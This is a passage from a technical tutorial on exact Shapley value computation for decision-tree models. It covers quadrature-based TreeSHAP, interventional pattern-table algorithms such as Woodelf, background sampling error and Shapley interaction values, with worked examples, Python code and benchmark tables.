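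With three features, we need two points. Suppose a leaf holds 8, its path tests three features that each halve the rows, and x passes all three tests. Then r = 1, every multiplier is 2, and B(p) = (1 + p)² for each feature. The two points are about 0.211 and 0.789, each with weight 1/2, and they give (1.211² + 1.789²)/2 = 2.333. The exact answer is 7/3, since the three features share 8 − 1 = 7 equally. A single point would give the Banzhaf value, 2.25.

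Rounding causes little trouble here. The quadrature points lie strictly between 0 and 1, so every factor 1 − p + pq_j is positive. The weights are positive too. Removing a feature means dividing by one positive number at each point. Some subtraction remains, because leaves can contribute with opposite signs and repeated features still need the cancelling step, but rounding errors aren't magnified from one coalition size to the next.

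Linear TreeSHAP goes wrong because it has to extrapolate half of the integral. Its polynomial is the same as this one apart from the change of variable y = p/(1 − p), so as p goes from 0 to 1, y goes from 0 to infinity. The algorithm uses points between −1 and 1, which cover only the half of the integral where y is below 1.

### The quadrature algorithm in code

The algorithm descends the tree once, carrying one number for each quadrature point. At each split it updates the product of expected factors, and on the way back up it adds the two children's numbers. Padding is unnecessary, since a null player's expected factor is 1 − p + p = 1.

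```python
import numpy as np

def quadrature_shap(root, x, M, points=8):
    t, weight = np.polynomial.legendre.leggauss(points)
    t, weight = (t + 1) / 2, weight / 2      # from [-1, 1] to [0, 1]
    phi = np.zeros(M)

    def term(q):
        return (q - 1) / (1 + (q - 1) * t)

    def recurse(node, q, c, share):          # q maps feature -> multiplier
        if node.is_leaf:
            return c * share * node.value
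        j = node.feature
        old = q.get(j, 1.0)
        hot = hot_child(node, x)
        total = np.zeros(points)
        for child in (node.left, node.right):
            w = child.cover / node.cover
            new = old / w if child is hot else 0.0
            c_new = c * (1 + (new - 1) * t) / (1 + (old - 1) * t)
            h = recurse(child, {**q, j: new}, c_new, share * w)
            phi[j] += weight @ (h * (term(new) - term(old)))
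            total += h
        return total

    recurse(root, {}, np.ones(points), 1.0)
    return phi
```

The function uses the same tree nodes and `hot_child` as the TreeSHAP code in the last section and assumes that every child has a cover above zero. With `points=1`, it returns 35 and 30 for Model B. For an exact result on a larger tree, `points` should be at least half the largest number of distinct features on any path.

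### TreeGrad-Shap

Li and colleagues were the first to use this integral to explain trees. Their TreeGrad algorithm computes every feature's weighted Banzhaf value at one p in time proportional to L. TreeGrad-Shap runs TreeGrad at up to D/2 values of p and adds up the results using the quadrature weights. Its total time is proportional to LD, as for Linear TreeSHAP, and its memory use can be kept proportional to L because each run can reuse the previous run's space.

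The error measurements used decision trees of increasing depth, trained on a dataset with 11 features, few enough to compute the true values by enumeration. Linear TreeSHAP's average error over five inputs was up to 10^15 times as large as TreeGrad-Shap's. If TreeGrad-Shap's error was near the limit of double precision, around 10^−16, then Linear TreeSHAP's error reached about 0.1.

The ratio applies to the deepest trees. At depths of 4 to 8, which are common in boosted models, the Vandermonde matrix is small and its errors rarely matter.

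### Eight points for every tree

In theory, a deep tree still needs many points, but Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) found in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that eight were enough in practice. For single features, their algorithm is mathematically the same as TreeGrad-Shap, except that it always uses eight points. The work per node no longer depends on the depth, and processors can handle the points in fixed groups with vector instructions, four at a time on a CPU. The same approach gives interaction values, which a later section covers.

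The researchers had worked on the earlier algorithms: Mitchell led the work on GPUTreeShap and Yu the work on Linear TreeSHAP. They compared the new method with XGBoost's existing code on 12 XGBoost models, trained on four datasets, by explaining 1,000 rows with each. On a CPU it was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84. These are some of the CPU times in seconds:

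| Model | Trees | Maximum depth | Most distinct features on a path | TreeSHAP | Quadrature-TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, small | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| California housing, large | 1,000 | 16 | 8 | 29.0 | 7.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, large | 10,000 | 16 | 16 | 51.8 | 5.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, sparse | 1,000 | 52 | 48 | 8.3 | 0.8 |

The gain is small for shallow trees, where TreeSHAP has few features to remove, and large for deep trees with many different features.

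To test precision, they retrained the last model with increasing depth limits and measured how far the sum of the Shapley values was from the correct total. TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth 32. The quadrature method remained accurate at every depth they tried, even with six points, and more than eight points brought no visible improvement.

Eight points are exact for paths with up to 16 distinct features, which covers 10 of the 12 models. The other two have paths with more distinct features. One of them, the Fashion-MNIST model, has up to 48 on a path, for which the theorem requires 24 points. In a separate comparison on nine of the models, including these two, the eight-point values differed from TreeGrad-Shap's by at most 2 × 10^−11.

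This works partly because the number of training rows limits the product of the multipliers on a path. If x passes every test on the path, that product is one divided by the leaf's cover share, so it can't exceed the number of rows. With 70,000 rows and 48 features, the geometric mean of the multipliers is at most about 1.26, so B(p) is a smooth curve that a few points capture well.

However, eight points aren't enough for every tree. Suppose a tree tests 48 different yes/no features in a chain, returning 1 if all the answers are "no" and 0 otherwise, and we explain an input with 48 "yes" answers. Only the "all no" leaf contributes, and all its multipliers are 0, so B(p) is −r(1 − p)^47. The exact Shapley value of each feature is −r/48, or −0.02083r, but eight points give −0.02044r, which is 1.9% too small in magnitude. With 20 features, the error is below one part in 100,000.

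I don't expect this error to appear often in real models, because an input rarely fails dozens of different tests on the same path. When the error does appear, the values no longer add up to the prediction minus v(∅), so it is easy to detect. Using 24 points removes it.

XGBoost has included the algorithm since version 3.3.0, according to its release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*. When announcing the release, the XGBoost developers (2026) gave better numerical stability and speed as the reasons. The current documentation lists it as the method for both CPUs and GPUs. The GPU code is newer, and version 3.4.0 fixed a fault in it on one type of Nvidia hardware (SM120), according to *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)*.

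Users don't have to change their code, since `predict(pred_contribs=True)` now runs the new algorithm. Wettenstein and colleagues add that SHAP's tree explainer passes path-dependent calculations for XGBoost models to XGBoost, so upgrading XGBoost speeds up those calculations in SHAP too.

### Tables and graphics processors

Before the polynomial methods, researchers tried to speed up TreeSHAP's own calculation. Yang's FastTreeSHAP has two versions. Version 1 takes time proportional to LD², like TreeSHAP, but requires fewer steps.

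At a given leaf, the sums that UNWIND computes depend only on which of the path's features the row x passes. A path with D features has 2^D such patterns, so version 2 computes the sums for all of them in advance, stores them in a table, and looks up the right ones for each row. Explaining a row then takes time proportional to LD.

The preparation takes time proportional to LD·2^D, and the tables have about L·2^D entries. At 8 bytes per entry, a tree of depth 8 with 256 leaves needs about 0.5 MB. A tree of depth 16 with 1,000 leaves needs about 0.5 GB, and an ensemble may have hundreds of such trees. In the timings by Yu and colleagues, version 2 reached its memory limit at depth 18 and fell back to version 1.

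Because version 2 needs preparation, it is faster than TreeSHAP only when the number of rows exceeds about 2^D/(D − 1), ignoring constant factors. This threshold is about 37 rows at depth 8 and 4,400 at depth 16.

Mitchell and colleagues instead ran TreeSHAP's calculation on graphics processors, pointing out that explaining a model's predictions can take longer than training it. Their method, GPUTreeShap, treats every path from the root to a leaf as a separate problem and solves many at once. The paths have different lengths, so it first packs them into groups that fill the processor evenly. The total work is still proportional to LD² for each tree. Wettenstein and colleagues could not run GPUTreeShap on models deeper than 32 levels. On the other 11 models, their own GPU version was between 1.84 and 6.95 times as fast as GPUTreeShap, partly because it needs the same eight numbers for every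 path and no packing is necessary.

### Using Banzhaf values instead

Karczmarz and colleagues proposed avoiding the rounding problem by explaining tree models with Banzhaf values instead of Shapley values. Banzhaf values need only p = 1/2, so computing them takes time proportional to L and involves none of the unstable steps. According to Wettenstein and colleagues, Karczmarz's group found that Banzhaf and Shapley values often give similar explanations for tree models.

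The main drawback is that Banzhaf values don't have the efficiency property. In the last section's tree of ten yes/no features, the Shapley values for an input with ten "yes" answers add up to 0.999. The Banzhaf values are 1.5^9/1,024, or about 0.038 each, and add up to only 0.375. Both methods rank the features the same way, but these Banzhaf values can't be presented as a division of the prediction.

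Quadrature also removes much of the reason for switching to Banzhaf values. It computes the Shapley value as a weighted average of a few weighted Banzhaf values, each as stable to compute as the ordinary one. The ordinary Banzhaf value is still faster than the fixed-point method by at most a factor of eight, which could matter for very large jobs that only need a rough ranking.

### Which algorithm to use

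This table compares the algorithms for one tree. The times are for explaining one row of data and leave out constant factors, except that the last two rows of the table include the number of points.

| Algorithm | Time | Memory | Numerical stability | Practical depth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | LD² | D² + M | unstable beyond depth 32 in tests | about 30 |
| FastTreeSHAP v1 | LD², fewer steps | D² + M | similar to TreeSHAP | about 30 |
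| FastTreeSHAP v2 | LD, after preparation of LD·2^D | L·2^D | rarely a problem at the depths it can handle | about 16, set by memory |
| GPUTreeShap | LD², in parallel | up to LD for the list of paths | similar to TreeSHAP | 32 |
| Linear TreeSHAP | LD | D² + M | errors grow exponentially with depth | below 20 |
| TreeGrad-Shap | L × d/2 | L, or D² + L if vectorised | stable | none |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | L × 8 | 8D + M | stable | none, but exact only up to 16 distinct features per path |

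For an XGBoost model, the simplest choice is version 3.3.0 or later, with no background data passed to SHAP. For models from other libraries, TreeSHAP is accurate enough for shallow trees, up to a depth of about 15. FastTreeSHAP v2 is worth trying if there are also thousands of rows to explain and enough memory for its tables.

Random forests often grow their trees until the leaves are nearly pure, which can make the trees 30 or more levels deep. A quadrature method with d/2 points suits these trees, where d is the largest number of distinct features on a path. d can be much smaller than the depth. In the benchmark's sparse model of California housing prices, the trees were up to 20 levels deep, but the data had only eight features, so four points gave exact values.

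## Computing exact values against a background dataset

The path-dependent algorithms get their weights from the covers in the model file. Algorithms for the interventional game instead compare the input x with background rows. By linearity, a feature's interventional value is the average of its baseline values over those rows, so we can start with one background row b and one leaf.

### One input, one background row, one leaf

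For a coalition S, the baseline game runs the tree on a mixed input, with x's values for the features in S and b's values for the rest. Whether this input reaches a given leaf depends on how x and b do on the path's tests of each feature:

- If both pass all the tests on a feature, it makes no difference whether the feature is present, so it is a null player.
- If only x passes, the mixed input can reach the leaf only when the feature is present. Call the set of these features P.
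- If only b passes, the mixed input can reach the leaf only when the feature is missing. Call the set of these features Q.
- If neither passes, no mixed input reaches the leaf, and the leaf contributes nothing.

So in the game for a leaf with value w, a coalition is worth w if it contains all of P and none of Q, and 0 otherwise.

Let p and q be the sizes of P and Q, and put these p + q features in a random order. A feature in P adds w only if it completes P before any member of Q has arrived. The order must therefore begin with the other p − 1 members of P, continue with this feature and end with Q, which happens in (p − 1)! q! of the (p + q)! orders. A feature in Q removes w only if it arrives right after all of P and before the rest of Q, which happens in p! (q − 1)! orders. This gives

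$$\phi_i = \frac{w}{p\binom{p+q}{p}} \ \text{ for } i \in P, \qquad \phi_j = -\frac{w}{q\binom{p+q}{p}} \ \text{ for } j \in Q.$$

Lundberg and colleagues published an algorithm based on this idea in 2020, but without a proof. Laberge and Pequignot (2022) gave one in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*.

If both sets contain features, the positive and negative shares cancel. Neither x nor b reaches such a leaf, but some mixtures of them do, so the leaf only moves credit from one feature to another. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) gives an example in which a leaf holds 4 and requires age below 55, blood sugar of at least 75 and cholesterol below 210. The person being explained is 35, with sugar 60 and cholesterol 200, and the background person is 60, with sugar 80 and cholesterol 180. Age is in P, sugar is in Q and cholesterol is a null player, so age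 gets 4/(1 × 2) = 2 and sugar gets −2.

The correlated Cough and Fever data show all the cases. We explain the person with both symptoms, and the two leaves that hold zero drop out again:

| Background row | Leaf | P | Q | Cough's share | Fever's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 90 | Cough, Fever | none | 45 | 45 |
| neither | 10 | Cough | Fever | 5 | −5 |
| Cough only | 90 | Fever | none | 0 | 90 |
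| Cough only | 10 | none | Fever | 0 | −10 |
| Fever only | 90 | Cough | none | 90 | 0 |
| Fever only | 10 | unreachable | | 0 | 0 |
| both | 90 | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| both | 10 | unreachable | | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two leaves gives the same baseline values as before for each kind of row, such as 50 for Cough and 40 for Fever against a row with neither symptom. Over the 100 rows, these values again average 29 for Cough and 24 for Fever.

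### The pairwise algorithm

A program can build P and Q on the way down the tree and skip every branch that no mixed input can reach. If x and b go to the same child at a split, the program follows them. If they go to different children and the split feature is already in P or Q, the program visits only x's child if the feature is in P, or only b's child if it is in Q. If the feature is in neither set, the program visits both children, adding the feature to P on x's side and to Q on b's side.

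```python
from math import comb

def baseline_shap(root, x, b, M):
    phi = [0.0] * M

    def recurse(node, P, Q):
        if node.is_leaf:
            c = comb(len(P) + len(Q), len(P))
            for i in P:
                phi[i] += node.value / (len(P) * c)
            for j in Q:
                phi[j] -= node.value / (len(Q) * c)
            return
        j = node.feature
        to_x, to_b = hot_child(node, x), hot_child(node, b)
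        if to_x is to_b or j in P:
            recurse(to_x, P, Q)
        elif j in Q:
            recurse(to_b, P, Q)
        else:
            recurse(to_x, P | {j}, Q)
            recurse(to_b, P, Q | {j})

    recurse(root, frozenset(), frozenset())
    return phi
```

Averaging the output over the background rows gives the interventional values. The code never subtracts one large number from another or divides by a small one, so it avoids the rounding problems of UNWIND.

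A small change handles categories that a dataset stores as several yes/no columns, such as one column per region. Laberge and Pequignot extend their proof to this case by treating a category's columns as one player. In the code, this means replacing `node.feature` with the column's group number and giving `phi` one entry per group.

For one pair of rows, the function visits each node of a tree at most once and loops over P and Q at each leaf it reaches. SHAP's implementation avoids the loop by passing the shares back up the tree, so its time per pair is proportional to L. With n rows to explain, m background rows and T trees, the total time is proportional to nmTL. Explaining 10,000 predictions against 10,000 background rows takes 100 million passes through every tree.

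### Counting patterns instead of rows

The only thing about b that affects a leaf's contribution is which of the path's features b passes. We can write this as a pattern with one bit per feature, 1 for pass and 0 for fail. A path with three features has only eight patterns, however many background rows there are. So we can go through the background once and count how many rows have each pattern at each leaf. This makes the time grow with n + m instead of n × m.

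Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023), in *Interventional SHAP Values and Interaction Values for Piecewise Linear Regression Trees*, used this idea to compute Shapley values. Two of them worked at SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. Their program sends each background row down both branches of every split and counts, at each node, how many rows passed which of the tests above it. To explain x, the program goes down the tree once more, and at each split it has up to three ways to continue:

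- to x's child, with the background rows that also go there
- to x's child, with the background rows that don't
- to the other child, with the background rows that go there

The fourth combination, in which neither x nor the background rows pass the test, contributes nothing. A tree of depth D can therefore have 3^D endpoints for each row we explain, and the total time is proportional to mTL + nT·3^D·D.

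In their largest test, Zern and colleagues explained 100 predictions from 1,000 trees of depth 10, using about 387,000 background rows. Counting the patterns took 207 seconds, and explaining the predictions then took 7.6 seconds. SHAP's pairwise algorithm took 19.9 seconds with a sample of 1,000 background rows, so it would have needed about two hours for the full background.

The method also covers trees whose leaves hold small linear regressions instead of single numbers. The LightGBM library can train such trees. For these trees, the program stores both the number of background rows with each pattern and the average of those rows.

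FastPD, the algorithm Liu and colleagues used for their comparisons with TreeSHAP, stores different counts. For every leaf and every subset S of the features on its path, it records how many background rows would reach the leaf if the tree ignored its splits on S. At Model B's leaf holding 90, 40 of the 100 rows reach the leaf normally, 50 would reach it without the Cough split, 50 without the Fever split and all 100 without either. For the person with both symptoms, this leaf therefore contributes 36 to the value of the empty coalition, 45 to Cough, 45 to Fever and 90 to both together. The leaf holding 10 adds 1 to the value of the empty coalition and 5 to the value of Cough. The totals are v(S) = 37, 50, 45 and 90, as in the interventional row of the earlier table.

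FastPD computes the coalition values themselves, which can be used to calculate Shapley values, interactions or partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies. It takes time proportional to T·2^(D+F)(n + m), where F is the number of distinct features in a tree, so it suits shallow trees. In the timing test where SHAP took 295 seconds to explain 8,000 rows against 8,000 background rows, FastPD and the method of Zern and colleagues each took about 1.3 seconds. Increasing both datasets from 1,000 rows to 8,000 multiplied SHAP's time by 61, close to the expected 64 (8 × 8).

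### Woodelf's pattern tables

Woodelf, by Nadel and Wettenstein, groups the rows we explain as well as the background rows. Two inputs with the same pattern at a leaf get the same contribution from it, so the program can compute each pattern's contribution once and look it up for every row.

For Model B, let the first bit of a pattern stand for the leaf's test on Cough and the second for its test on Fever. This table gives Cough's share at a leaf worth 1, for every combination of patterns. A dash marks combinations for which no mixed input reaches the leaf:

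| x's pattern | Background 00 | Background 01 | Background 10 | Background 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | – | – | – | −1/2 |
| 01 | – | – | −1/2 | −1 |
| 10 | – | 1/2 | – | 0 |
| 11 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The entries come from the closed form. For example, in the bottom left cell, x passes both tests and the background row passes neither, so P contains both features and Cough gets 1/2.

At the leaf holding 90, the shares of background rows with patterns 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Multiplying the entries in each row of the table by the matching shares, summing them and multiplying the sum by 90 gives one number for each pattern of x. The leaf holding 10 uses the same table with the shares 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, because a person with a fever fails that leaf's second test.

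| x's pattern | Cough's share, leaf 90 | Cough's share, leaf 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | −18 | −0.5 |
| 01 | −40.5 | −3 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 11 | 27 | 4.5 |

The person with both symptoms has pattern 11 at the first leaf and 10 at the second, so Cough gets 27 + 2 = 29. For someone with only a cough, the patterns are 10 and 11, and Cough gets 4.5 + 4.5 = 9. These eight numbers cover every possible input, so no further calculation is needed for anyone else.

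The same tables also give path-dependent values if we replace the observed pattern shares with products of cover shares. With Cough at the root, half the rows pass the Cough test and 80% of those pass the Fever test, so the products for the leaf holding 90 are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. In the path-dependent game, 40% of people therefore have a fever and no cough, when only 10% do in the data. Cough gets 40.5 from this leaf and 0.5 from the other, which add up to the 41 found earlier for the path-dependent game.

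Each feature on a path allows three of the four combinations of bits, so a table for d features has 3^d usable cells out of 4^d. This is at most 729 cells at depth 6 and 531,441 at depth 12. Woodelf goes through the cells once per leaf, whereas the method of Zern and colleagues can go through 3^D combinations for every row it explains. Woodelf's total time is proportional to mTL + nTLD + TL·3^D·D, so the exponential term doesn't grow with the data. Paths of the same length with no repeated features can also share tables, because the tables depend on the order of the bits and not on which features they stand for.

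### From eight years to seconds

Nadel and Wettenstein tested Woodelf on the KDD Cup 1999 data, a network intrusion benchmark, with 2,984,154 rows to explain, 4,898,431 background rows and 127 features. The models had 100 trees with a maximum depth of 6.

| Method | Time | How they obtained the figure |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, pairwise, CPU | 8 years | scaled up from 100 background rows, which took 90 minutes |
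| SHAP, pairwise, GPU | 3 months | scaled up from 100 background rows, which took 160 seconds |
| Zern and colleagues, CPU | 44 minutes | measured |
| Woodelf, CPU | 162 seconds | measured |
| Woodelf, GPU | 16 seconds | measured |

The extrapolation to eight years is fairly safe, because the pairwise algorithm does the same work for each additional background row, and its running time grew in proportion in runs with 10, 20 and 50 rows. The comparison between Woodelf and the method of Zern and colleagues is less exact, because their method doesn't support XGBoost and ran on a similar LightGBM model instead. To check accuracy, Nadel and Wettenstein compared Woodelf with SHAP on 1,000 rows of another dataset with 80 background rows, and no value differed by more than 0.00001.

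Depth 6, XGBoost's default, is favourable for pattern tables because the part of Woodelf's formula with 3^D comes to about 30 million steps, compared with more than 100 billion for the parts that depend on the data. Each extra level roughly triples the size of the largest tables. According to *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026), LightGBM doesn't limit depth by default, and a study of 38 datasets found that the best maximum depth for XGBoost was around 13.

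### Deeper trees

WOODELF-HD, a version of Woodelf for deep trees, replaces 3^D with 2^D. It relies on a regularity in the Cough table, which can be split into quarters by the first bit of each pattern. The top left quarter is empty because neither row passes the Cough test. The bottom right quarter, where both rows pass, is the sum of the top right and bottom left quarters. This is always true because Shapley values are linear, and a leaf that does not depend on whether a feature is present is the sum of one leaf that requires the feature and one that requires its absence.

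The same rule applies inside each quarter, so the whole table can be computed from the diagonal that runs from top right to bottom left. Here that diagonal holds −1/2, −1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. The program stores only these 2^d numbers and multiplies the table by the pattern shares in about d·2^d steps. For a path with 15 features, this takes roughly 490,000 steps instead of 14 million. The program also merges repeated tests on a feature, so d counts distinct features, and it handles one leaf at a time to save memory.

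Wettenstein and colleagues timed the methods on a fraud detection dataset with 118,108 rows to explain and 472,432 background rows. They used 100 LightGBM trees and a machine with 50 GB of memory:

| Maximum depth | SHAP, pairwise | Zern and colleagues | Woodelf | WOODELF-HD, CPU | WOODELF-HD, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 days* | 186 seconds | 12 seconds | 14 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 12 | 97 days* | 3.8 hours | 58 minutes | 104 seconds | 99 seconds |
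| 15 | 134 days* | 12.8 hours* | 36 hours* | 285 seconds | 171 seconds |
| 21 | 209 days* | out of memory | out of memory | 3 hours | 12 minutes |

Times marked with an asterisk are extrapolated, from 10 background rows for SHAP and from a single tree for the others. The paper's headline speedup of 162 times at depth 15 is based on a measured time and one of these estimates, while its speedup of 33 times at depth 12 is based on two measured times.

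Every known algorithm for exact interventional values scales badly in one respect. The pairwise algorithm is polynomial in depth, but its running time grows with n times m. The pattern methods grow with n plus m, but are exponential in the number of features on a path. Wettenstein and colleagues describe the ultimate goal as finding an algorithm that avoids both problems, or proving that none exists. For now, the pairwise algorithm is the better choice for very deep trees and few predictions. For a path with 30 distinct features, the pattern methods need tables of about a billion numbers, while the pairwise algorithm can explain 100 predictions against 500 background rows by processing 50,000 pairs.

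### What a smaller background costs

Using fewer background rows makes the pairwise algorithm fast enough to be practical, and SHAP uses at most 100 by default. The result is exact for the rows used, but it has sampling error as an estimate of the values for the full background.

Let σ be the standard deviation of a feature's baseline values across the full background. The average over m randomly chosen rows then has a standard error of

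$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}},$$

which is slightly lower if the sample is a large part of the background. To halve the error, we need four times as many rows.

In the Cough and Fever data, Cough's baseline values are 0 for half the rows, 90 for a tenth and 50 for the rest. Their mean is 29 and their variance is 0.1 × 90² + 0.4 × 50² − 29² = 969, so σ is about 31.1. The same calculation gives 26.5 for Fever and 38.3 for the difference between the two. The standard errors are:

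| Background rows | Cough (29) | Fever (24) | Difference (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With 100 rows, Fever ranks above Cough about one time in ten. To be 95% sure of getting Cough's value within 1 point, we need about 3,700 rows.

The error from using a background sample doesn't average out if we explain more predictions, because they all use the same sample. In a linear model, for example, if the sample's average for a feature with coefficient β is too high by 2, the feature's Shapley value is off by 2β for every prediction.

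Rare feature values are a particular problem because a small background sample can miss them entirely. Suppose that 1% of the background has some medical condition and that the model splits on it. A random sample of 100 rows contains nobody with the condition 37% of the time. When that happens, the condition's Shapley value is exactly zero for anyone without it, however much the model depends on it.

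Zern and colleagues measured the loss on three datasets, using trees with linear leaves. They compared values from a subsample with those from the whole background by an R² score, which is 1 for perfect agreement:

| Dataset | 100 rows, average | 100 rows, worst of 10 runs | 1,000 rows, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| cpu_act | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.983 |
| house_16H | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.980 |
| sulfur | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.998 |

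Since the shortfall from 1 reflects the squared error, it should shrink about tenfold with ten times as many rows. It did on cpu_act and sulfur, but on house_16H it shrank only by a factor of 2.5. On all three datasets, using the whole background with pattern counts took less time than using 100 rows without them, so subsampling had no advantage.

Liu and colleagues found smaller losses in most of their 96 datasets. With 50 background rows, 18 datasets had a leading effect that was off by more than 30%, twice as many as with 100 rows. They suggest computing the values with 100 rows and again with 200, then comparing the results. If the 200 rows include the first 100, the typical change between the two results equals the standard error of the second, so it gives a rough idea of the remaining error. The pairwise algorithm allows a more precise check with almost no extra computation, because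 it already computes a baseline value for every background row. Dividing the standard deviation of those values by √m, where m is the number of background rows, gives the standard error for each feature and each prediction.

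## Splitting attributions into main effects and interactions

Every algorithm described so far returns one number per feature. With independent symptoms, Model B gives Cough 35 points and Fever 30. The 35 doesn't show how much comes from the cough itself and how much comes from having a cough and a fever together.

### What a single value merges

The functional decomposition separates the two by giving every set of features its own term. The empty set's term is v(∅). A feature's main effect is what it adds alone, v({i}) − v(∅), and a pair's interaction is what the pair adds beyond its two main effects. In general, the term for a set A is whatever remains of v(A) after subtracting the terms of all its smaller subsets:

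$$m_A = \sum_{U \subseteq A} (-1)^{|A|-|U|}\, v(U).$$

In Model B, the main effects are 25 for Cough and 20 for Fever, and the interaction is 90 − 50 − 45 + 25 = 20. These are the team weights from the first section's uniqueness argument, where each team split its weight equally. A feature therefore receives its main effect, half of each pairwise term, a third of each three-way term, and so on:

$$\phi_i = m_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} m_{ij} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} m_{ijk} + \dots + \frac{1}{M}\, m_N.$$

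A feature's main effect and its share of the interactions can cancel. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, take the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. For the input (1, −0.7), the interventional Shapley value of x₁ is zero, because its main effect is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4. Someone who saw only the zero would think that x₁ played no part in the prediction.

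### The Shapley interaction value

With more than two features, a pair's joint effect can depend on which other features are present. For a coalition S of the others, the joint effect is

$$\nabla_{ij}(S) = v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S).$$

The Shapley interaction value averages this over coalitions, as the Shapley value does for a single feature:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{S \not\ni i,j} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\nabla_{ij}(S).$$

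Lundberg and colleagues included the factor 1/2 so that the cells for (i, j) and (j, i) each hold half of the pair's effect. They defined the main effect as the remainder, Φ_ii = φ_i − Σ Φ_ij, summing over all j other than i. The result is a symmetric matrix. Each row adds up to a feature's Shapley value, and all the cells together add up to the prediction minus v(∅). For Model B:

| | Cough | Fever | Row total |
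|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Fever | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Nadel and Wettenstein use a definition that does not halve the effect and gives 20 for this pair, so it helps to check the row totals before comparing two libraries.

The matrix stops matching the functional decomposition once three or more features interact. Suppose a game is worth 1 if three features are all present and 0 otherwise. Its only non-zero term is the three-way one, and each feature's Shapley value is 1/3. A pair's joint effect is 0 without the third feature and 1 with it, which averages to 1/2 and is split into 1/4 for each of the pair's two cells. Each diagonal cell is then 1/3 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/6, a negative "main effect" for a feature that does nothing alone. In general, a pair's index includes half of every three-way term that contains the pair, a third of every such four-way term, and so on, according to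 the weights listed in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026).

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that the matrix recovers the true main effects and pairwise terms if the model contains no interactions among three or more features and the game is interventional, or conditional with independent features. They also defined n-Shapley values, which show interactions of up to n features and distribute any higher-order interactions among the lower-order terms. The case n = 1 gives ordinary Shapley values, n = 2 gives the matrix above, and n = M gives the full decomposition.

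### The game changes the interaction too

Interactions depend on the game even more than Shapley values do. These are the terms for the correlated Cough and Fever data, calculated from the coalition values given earlier:

| Game | Cough's main effect | Fever's main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, Cough at the root | 37 | 8 | 8 |
| Path-dependent, Fever at the root | 13 | 35 | 5 |
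| Interventional | 13 | 8 | 32 |
| Conditional | 37 | 35 | −19 |

Every row adds up to 53. The interventional interaction is large and positive because the model gives a high score only to people with both symptoms. The conditional interaction is negative because the two symptoms usually occur together, so the second adds little information.

The conditional interaction between two features can be nonzero even if the model uses only one of them. In the earlier example, where the model returns x₁ and ignores an identical x₂, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2. To find out whether a model combines two features, we need the interventional or baseline game. The path-dependent interaction is a poor substitute when the features are correlated.

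### Two runs of TreeSHAP per feature

The joint effect ∇_ij(S) is feature i's marginal contribution when j is present, minus its marginal contribution when j is missing. So Φ_ij is half the difference between two Shapley values of feature i, one from a game where j is always present and one from a game where j is always missing. In Model B, Fever adds 40 points if Cough is always present and 20 if Cough is always missing, so Φ_ij is 10.

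Lundberg and colleagues therefore ran TreeSHAP twice for each feature j, once with j forced present and once with it forced missing. This takes time proportional to TMLD², M times as long as computing the Shapley values alone.

### Interactions of any order

Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, introduced TreeSHAP-IQ, which computes interactions among any number of features in one pass down each tree. It uses the fact that adding feature i to a coalition multiplies a leaf's value by q_i. For a pair, this gives

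$$\nabla_{ij}(S) = (q_i-1)(q_j-1)\,v(S),$$

and a larger set has one such factor per member. In Model B, the leaf holding 90 contributes 1 × 1 × 22.5 and the leaf holding 10 contributes 1 × (−1) × 2.5, which add up to 20. If a path never tests one of the features, that feature's factor is zero and the leaf contributes nothing.

What remains is a Shapley-weighted average of v(S) over the path's other features. TreeSHAP-IQ finds it as Linear TreeSHAP does, but divides the polynomial by the factors of all the interacting features instead of one. For interactions among s features, its time per tree is proportional to

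$$LD\binom{M-1}{s-1}.$$

It stores polynomials in the same form as Linear TreeSHAP, so it probably shares that algorithm's rounding errors on deep trees.

Wettenstein and colleagues extended the quadrature method in the same way. For a set A of s interacting features, a leaf contributes

$$\int_0^1 r \prod_{j\in A}(q_j-1)\prod_{j\notin A}(1-p+p\,q_j)\,dp,$$

where the second product covers the path's other features. Each member of A takes one factor containing p out of the integral, so the polynomial's degree is at most d − s. Exact integration needs (d − s + 1)/2 points, rounded up. With 10 distinct features on a path, that is five points for Shapley values and four for three-way interactions.

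The earlier `quadrature_shap` function needs only a few more lines to return pairwise values. After creating `inter = np.zeros((M, M))` at the top, we replace the line that updates `phi[j]` with these:

```python
            change = h * (term(new) - term(old))
            phi[j] += weight @ change
            for k, qk in q.items():      # features tested higher up
                if k != j:
                    half = weight @ (change * term(qk)) / 2
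                    inter[j, k] += half
                    inter[k, j] += half
```

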